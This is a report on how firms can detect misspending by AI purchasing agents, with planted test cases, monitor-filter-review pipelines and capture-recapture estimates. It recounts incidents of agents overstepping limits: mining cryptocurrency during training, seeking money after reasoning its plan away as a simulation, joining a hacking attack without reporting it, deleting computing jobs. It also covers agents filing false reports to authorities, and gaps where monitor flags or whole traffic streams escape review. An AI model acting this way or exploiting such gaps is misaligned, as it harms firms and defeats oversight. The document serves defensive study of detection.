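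**Cryptocurrency mining.** *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by researchers at Alibaba, describes an agent that diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining during training without being instructed to. Of these cases, this is the most similar to an employee's private use of company resources, though there is no evidence that the agent had any use for the money.

The researchers learned of this from a firewall at Alibaba's cloud service, not from the agent's log. The firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their servers, and they first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When the violations kept recurring, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular actions by the agent. Without those records they might have kept looking for a human intruder, but they might not have read them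 for a long time if the firewall had not flagged the traffic.

In one of the three Anthropic intrusions, Claude Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number. It needed one to set up an email account for its test and could not find a free number. All of the attempts to get money failed, and it eventually found an email provider that did not ask for a number.

Anthropic learned of this from the transcript. No other record that a firm normally checks would have shown it, since no payment took place. An employee's failed attempt to defraud the firm may likewise leave no trace in the books, but an agent's log records all of its failed attempts, which can then serve as a warning.

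The model also stated its reasoning fairly openly in the transcript. Early in the run, it noted that its plan would be unacceptable if the internet it could see was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A monitor looking for an agent that talks itself out of an objection would have had plenty of evidence, but the usual monitoring was off.

In the flight bookings and the refund case, researchers read the logs because they were studying the agents' behaviour. Purchases don't usually get that much attention. The mining case may be a better guide to an ordinary company, where the first sign of trouble is more likely to be an odd bill or an alert from another system.

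### Who sends the tips

Employees send more than half of the tips that expose fraud by other employees. If agents take over purchasing, receiving and bookkeeping, many of the people who would have sent those tips will no longer be close enough to the work to notice misconduct. Vendors, customers and victims could still send tips, but how much they help depends on the scheme.

Outsiders are most useful for exposing misconduct when it costs them money. A customer who doesn't get a refund will usually ask for it, and a vendor whose payment went to the wrong account will send a reminder. None of the three schemes compared here has such a victim. A fictitious vendor can't complain, and a real vendor that sells an agent unnecessary computing capacity benefits from the sale. A vendor that receives one purchase split into two orders has no reason to care about the buyer's approval limit. A competitor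 that lost the contract might complain, but it seldom knows the details.

The people who supposedly received the goods or services are better placed to notice a false charge. A facilities manager, for example, knows that no consultant inspected the warehouse, but doesn't know that the firm has paid for an inspection. If people handle the invoices, one of them may mention the payment to the manager over lunch. If agents handle them, the firm has to make sure the manager finds out, for instance by sending each manager a monthly list of the services bought on their behalf. This costs very little, and a manager who sees a false charge on the list will probably report it.

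Other agents could in principle report misconduct as human colleagues do, since they can see each other's orders, messages and deliveries, but the evidence from the Hugging Face attack is discouraging. METR and Redwood searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, fewer than one in 200, and none alerted anyone.

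The agents had mundane reasons for not reporting what they saw. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach a person and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the agents' own message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but didn't report it either. Another agent asked the group whether it could email an outside researcher, and dropped the idea when a second agent objected on ethical grounds. The agents' objections did not reach anyone at OpenAI.

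This sample is biased towards agents that stayed silent, because nearly all of the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, and most of those had joined the attack. The agents also had no reporting channel. An agent in a normal firm, with an instruction to report irregular payments and a tool for doing so, might behave very differently.

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues placed AI agents in staged situations where the agents came across evidence of misconduct while doing another task. How often they reported it to outsiders varied widely between families of models. Instructions that encouraged moral behaviour made reports much more common. More complex tasks, additional tools and a detailed procedure to follow each made reports rarer.

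The last two findings are bad news for a firm that hopes for spontaneous tips, because real purchasing agents have demanding tasks, many tools and detailed procedures. The finding about instructions is more encouraging, because a firm can write a duty to report into its agents' instructions.

Agents also make the opposite mistake of reporting things that aren't wrong. When Anthropic tested models with *Petri* (2025), its automated tool for exploring how models behave, some tried to report fictional companies for harmless acts such as putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent running a simulated vending machine business decided to close it, which the simulation did not allow. When the business kept paying its ordinary fee of $2 a day, the agent tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

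Checking the log would have cleared up that accusation quickly, because the fee was part of the agent's instructions. But an agent's reports should still go to someone inside the firm first, because a false accusation like this one could do more damage than a $1,280 invoice if it were sent to the police or a vendor's bank.

A reporting agent that sees only the same invoice as everyone else is really just another monitor, and an unpredictable one. It becomes more like a colleague when it knows something that the purchasing agent's log doesn't contain. Suppose the example firm has a separate agent that handles building access, and it receives a list of consultants who have billed for visits. If it reports 20% of the fictitious payments and its misses are independent, the firm has a 67% chance each month of hearing about at least one of the five:

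1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵ ≈ 67%

If the agent also wrongly reports 0.1% of the firm's proper purchases, it will send about ten false reports a month, which reviewers could check in two or three hours.

This can work with a simple access agent, provided it has a record of visitors that the purchasing agent can't edit and a person reads its reports. The purchasing agent must also be unable to send it explanations, which might persuade it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that came across the message board soon adopted the group's aims, and more than 90% of those active at the height of the attack joined in.

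## How to measure detection and compare agents with employees

Somebody noticed every incident described above, so none of them shows how much misconduct gets past an organisation's checks. A firm can measure this with planted cases, the harmless imitations of misconduct suggested earlier. US regulators already require similar tests in other fields, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples without being told the known results.

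### Building and planting the cases

The firm first chooses which schemes to test, because the result won't cover any others. Suppose the example firm plants 60 cases over a year: 20 payments to fictitious vendors, 20 private purchases and 20 split orders. Each false invoice should come from a different vendor. Twenty invoices from the same vendor would be close to a single test, since a reviewer who recognises one as false can quickly find the rest.

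The firm can plant a fictitious vendor fairly easily by registering a shell company, opening a bank account for it and sending the agent an invoice for $1,280. If the agent pays, its log is entirely genuine and the money returns to the firm. If the agent refuses, the firm learns something about prevention but has one fewer planted case for measuring detection.

To test the other two schemes, the firm needs a culprit. It can tell a copy of the agent to split an order and log the halves as unrelated needs, then leave that instruction out of the reviewers' copy of the log. Someone also has to check the agent's written reasoning for giveaways, such as a remark that it is splitting the order as instructed.

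How closely the cases resemble real misconduct can matter more than how many there are. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported how often one of its monitors flagged several kinds of test material:

| Test material | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Internal transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or a security risk | 5 of 7 |
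| Attack strategies that a METR employee devised with moderate effort | 7.5 of 10 |
| The best human attack strategy from the same exercise | About 0% |

A company that used only the first kind of material would conclude that its monitor misses nothing.

Only two or three people should know about the planted cases, perhaps the head of internal audit and someone in finance who can return the money. They keep a list of the cases and step in before a reviewer accuses a colleague or calls the police. They also keep the results out of the agent's training and memory.

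The firm should spread the planted cases out over time, because people recognise common targets more often than rare ones. Planting all 60 in one month would make improper purchases thirteen times as common as usual, and even five a month would double the usual number. Pistillo and colleagues add that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so detection rates are probably higher for planted cases than for real ones.

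The cases also have to go where the checks are weakest. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document, one of Anthropic's monitors reads 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. All the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Even if a monitor recognised 95% of the misconduct it read, it would catch only about 0.2% of the misconduct in that traffic.

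The same commentary describes agents that no monitor covered. An employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and people found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Test cases planted in logged activity would not have exposed this gap in monitoring. In the example firm, the equivalent is an employee's private agent that has the company card number.

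If the firm reviews a random 2% of its purchases, only about one of the 60 planted cases will reach a reviewer. The firm already knows how often it selects a purchase, so it can instead put the cases directly into the reviewers' batches and measure only how often reviewers recognize them.

### What 60 cases can prove

Suppose the firm's checks catch all 60 cases. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because a check that misses a few percent of cases will sometimes catch 60 in a row. If the miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

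(1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases, which here gives 5%.

| Planted cases, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

With one miss among the 60, the bound rises to 7.7%. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, and they apply only to misconduct like the planted cases, in the same proportions. Only 20 of the cases involve fictitious vendors, so the bound for those alone is 14%, even if the firm caught them all. The test doesn't measure detection of kickbacks, because the firm planted none.

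The result also goes out of date when the checks change. Anthropic says it regularly updates the filters applied to its monitor's flags without measuring how many more real cases the updated filters discard. A firm that also updates its filters regularly should plant new cases after each major change.

### Flags that never reach a person

The firm should record what happens to each case at every stage. Suppose the monitor flags 54 of the 60 cases, a filter meant to remove false alarms keeps 27 of those, reviewers recognise 18 as misspending, and someone stops further payments in 17. A vendor could truthfully advertise the monitor's detection rate as 90%, but the whole process stopped further payments in only 28% of cases.

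Anthropic's process has similar stages. In April, its filter discarded 95% of the initial flags from the monitor in the table above. To test the filter, staff put five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four got through the filter. That is encouraging, but with only five cases, the true share of such transcripts that would get through could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. In two real incidents, the model inadvertently deleted many computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the filter concentrated on other kinds of risk.

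Time to detection also has stages. Pistillo and colleagues separate the time from the act to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. Almost 90% of the delay came after review began, so a faster monitor would have shortened it only slightly.

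A test during a quiet month may also not show how the process performs in a busy one. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 transcripts a week. At that pace, the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear, although staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

### What AI companies disclose about their own monitoring

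AI companies have more experience with these tests than most organisations, because they already use monitors on their internal agents. In 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, examined their published results in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. It found that only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have published information about offline monitoring, in which a monitor reads an agent's transcript after the agent has acted. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents works this way and passes suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

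Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge from the published results how well the whole process works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but later filters can discard the flags. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case its employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

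The table compares GovAI's five recommendations with what the two companies had disclosed by November 2026, including figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues.

| GovAI's recommendation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of output monitored in each type of deployment | Sampling rates for several kinds of traffic | Monitoring in "most" deployment settings |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | 4 of 5 in one small test | Only the comparison with employees' reports |
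| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | No public test of reviewers | No public test of reviewers |
| Report the time from attack to detection | Human review almost always within a week | Times for individual incidents |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Attacks by an outside tester, among others | Failures planted in real transcripts by an outside tester |

The first row needs some explanation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) states that developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agents' activity they monitor. Anthropic's sampling rates come close to such a disclosure, but a reader can't combine them into an overall share without knowing how much traffic each covers. The rates are also partly out of date, since Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended offline monitoring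 to most other internal uses of agents that run on its leading models.

The third row shows the most serious gap. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Detection therefore depends almost entirely on the filters choosing the right 50 and on reviewers recognising a problem when they read one. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its final summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

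A firm could follow all five recommendations for its purchasing agent at modest cost. For the third, it would need to plant a few invoices a month and record what each reviewer did with them.

### Estimating what nobody found

Planted cases measure how well a firm finds the kinds of misconduct it thought to plant. To estimate how much real misconduct it has missed, the firm can run two independent checks of the same purchases and compare what they find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

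Suppose a monitor finds 20 improper purchases in a year's records, internal auditors working separately find 15, and 10 are on both lists. The auditors found 10 of the monitor's 20 cases, so their detection rate seems to be about 50%. If their 15 cases are half of all the improper purchases, there are 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two checks together found 25 cases (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

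The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the auditors are no more likely to find a case because the monitor found it. In practice, some cases are easy for everyone. Suppose there are really 100 improper purchases. Each check finds 80% of the 50 easy ones and 20% of the 50 hard ones:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each check | 40 | 10 | 50 |
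| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |

The estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. The firm would have found 66 cases and would think 8 remained, when 34 did. If neither check could recognise the hard cases, the estimate would leave them out.

OpenAI's comparison with its employees' reports is an extreme version of this. If employees report 15 cases and the monitor flags all 15 along with 185 other genuine ones, the formula gives 200 × 15 / 15 = 200, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. But the formula would give the same answer even if there were a thousand more cases that only a much more careful reader could recognise.

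Shared gaps in the records cause the same problem. Anthropic's July search of 141,006 test runs found no incident from before April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in August, a much larger search found an incident from January. Rechecking only the original 141,006 runs could not have found anything outside them.

The estimate can also be too high. If the monitor concentrates on new vendors and the auditors on old ones, their lists will hardly overlap. With two shared cases instead of ten, the estimate would rise to 150.

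The best second check therefore covers the same purchases but relies on different evidence. If the monitor reads logs, the second check could be to ask the supposed recipients of a service whether they received it. A convincing invoice wouldn't influence their answers, so the two checks would be less likely to miss the same cases. Someone also has to confirm each case before counting it, because false alarms that appear on only one list inflate the estimate.

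### Designing a fair comparison

No published study seems to have compared the detection of misspending by agents and employees under the same conditions, and existing incident data can't replace such a study. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of 480 recorded AI incidents, or 5%. But the database probably leaves out many incidents that companies noticed and resolved privately. ACFE's data on employees, by contrast, omit fraud that was never detected. Any difference between the two datasets would therefore mostly reflect how they were compiled.

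A fair trial would randomly assign purchase requests to employees or agents. Otherwise a firm would probably give its agents the routine orders, where misconduct is easier to notice. Both groups would have the same spending limits, approved vendors and approval rules, and reviewers would spend the same number of hours on each group. The organisers would plant the same schemes in both. To simulate a fictitious vendor, they could send equally convincing invoices to each group. To simulate split orders, they could ask a few trusted employees to split purchases and instruct copies of the agent to do the same.

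The agents would have fuller records than the employees, because that difference is part of what the trial is testing. But if a monitor checks only the agents' records, a good result for the agents could be due to the monitor, which might have worked on employees' records too. A third group, of employees with the same monitor, would separate the effect of the monitor from that of the fuller records.

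The trial needs four measures:

- **Share detected.** The organisers count every planted scheme, including those that nobody finds.
- **Time to detection.** A scheme still undetected when the trial ends stays in the calculation. If fewer than half have come to light by then, the trial has no median to report.
- **Loss before detection.** This matters because an agent may spend faster than an employee.
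- **False accusations.** A group could detect everything by questioning every purchase, so the organisers also count the proper purchases that reviewers wrongly question.

With 60 schemes in each group, the trial could easily distinguish a detection rate of 66% from one near 100%, but it would need about 140 in each group to distinguish 66% from 50%. If a single firm planted that many fictitious vendors at once, they would be unrealistically common, so the trial would need several firms or several years.

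### One trial, two results

Suppose each group makes 10,000 purchases a month for a year and gets 33 hours of review a month. Each planted vendor collects five payments of $1,280 a month. Reviewers question half of the false payments they read and 5% of the proper ones, and a phone call to the supposed recipient then shows whether a questioned payment is false. As before, missing one payment doesn't make a reviewer more likely to miss the next. The numbers below are for one planted vendor at a time.

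For employees, reviewers read a random 2% of purchases. There is also a 4% chance each month that a colleague, vendor or manager reports the scheme. That figure is invented, but it makes the median time to detection eight months, the same as ACFE's median for frauds by ordinary employees. The chance that a scheme escapes for a month is

0.99⁵ × 0.96 ≈ 0.913

For agents, a monitor reads everything, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. Reviewing its flags takes about 26 of the 33 hours. Nobody sends tips, because nobody who could recognise the false invoices ever hears of them. The chance of escaping for a month is

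(1 − 0.90 × 0.5)⁵ ≈ 0.05

| | Employees | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes detected within the year | 66% | Nearly 100% |
| Median time to detection | Month 8 | Month 1 |
| Average loss per scheme within the year | $48,900 | $6,700 |
| Proper purchases wrongly questioned each month | 10 | 5 |

The agents do better on every measure. Now change one assumption for both groups: nothing in the invoices, vendor entries or logs distinguishes the fictitious vendor from a real one. The monitor then flags false payments only as often as proper ones, 1% of the time, and reviewers question only 5% of those they read. The monthly chances of escaping become

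employees: (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)⁵ × 0.96 ≈ 0.955

agents: (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.998

| | Employees | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes detected within the year | 42% | 3% |
| Median time to detection | Month 16, if the trial continued | More than 20 years |
| Average loss per scheme within the year | $60,400 | $75,800 |
| Proper purchases wrongly questioned each month | 10 | 5 |

The employees' schemes now come to light much sooner, almost entirely because of tips.

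With these numbers, reviewers detect more of the agents' schemes than of the employees' as long as fewer than about 46% of the planted vendors are the kind that leaves no trace. A published trial should report detection rates for the two kinds of vendor separately, because the overall rate depends on how many of each the organisers chose.

Sending managers a monthly list of services, as suggested earlier, would remove most of the agents' disadvantage in the second case. If the list led to tips at the same 4% monthly rate, the share of the agents' schemes detected within the year would rise from 3% to about 41%.
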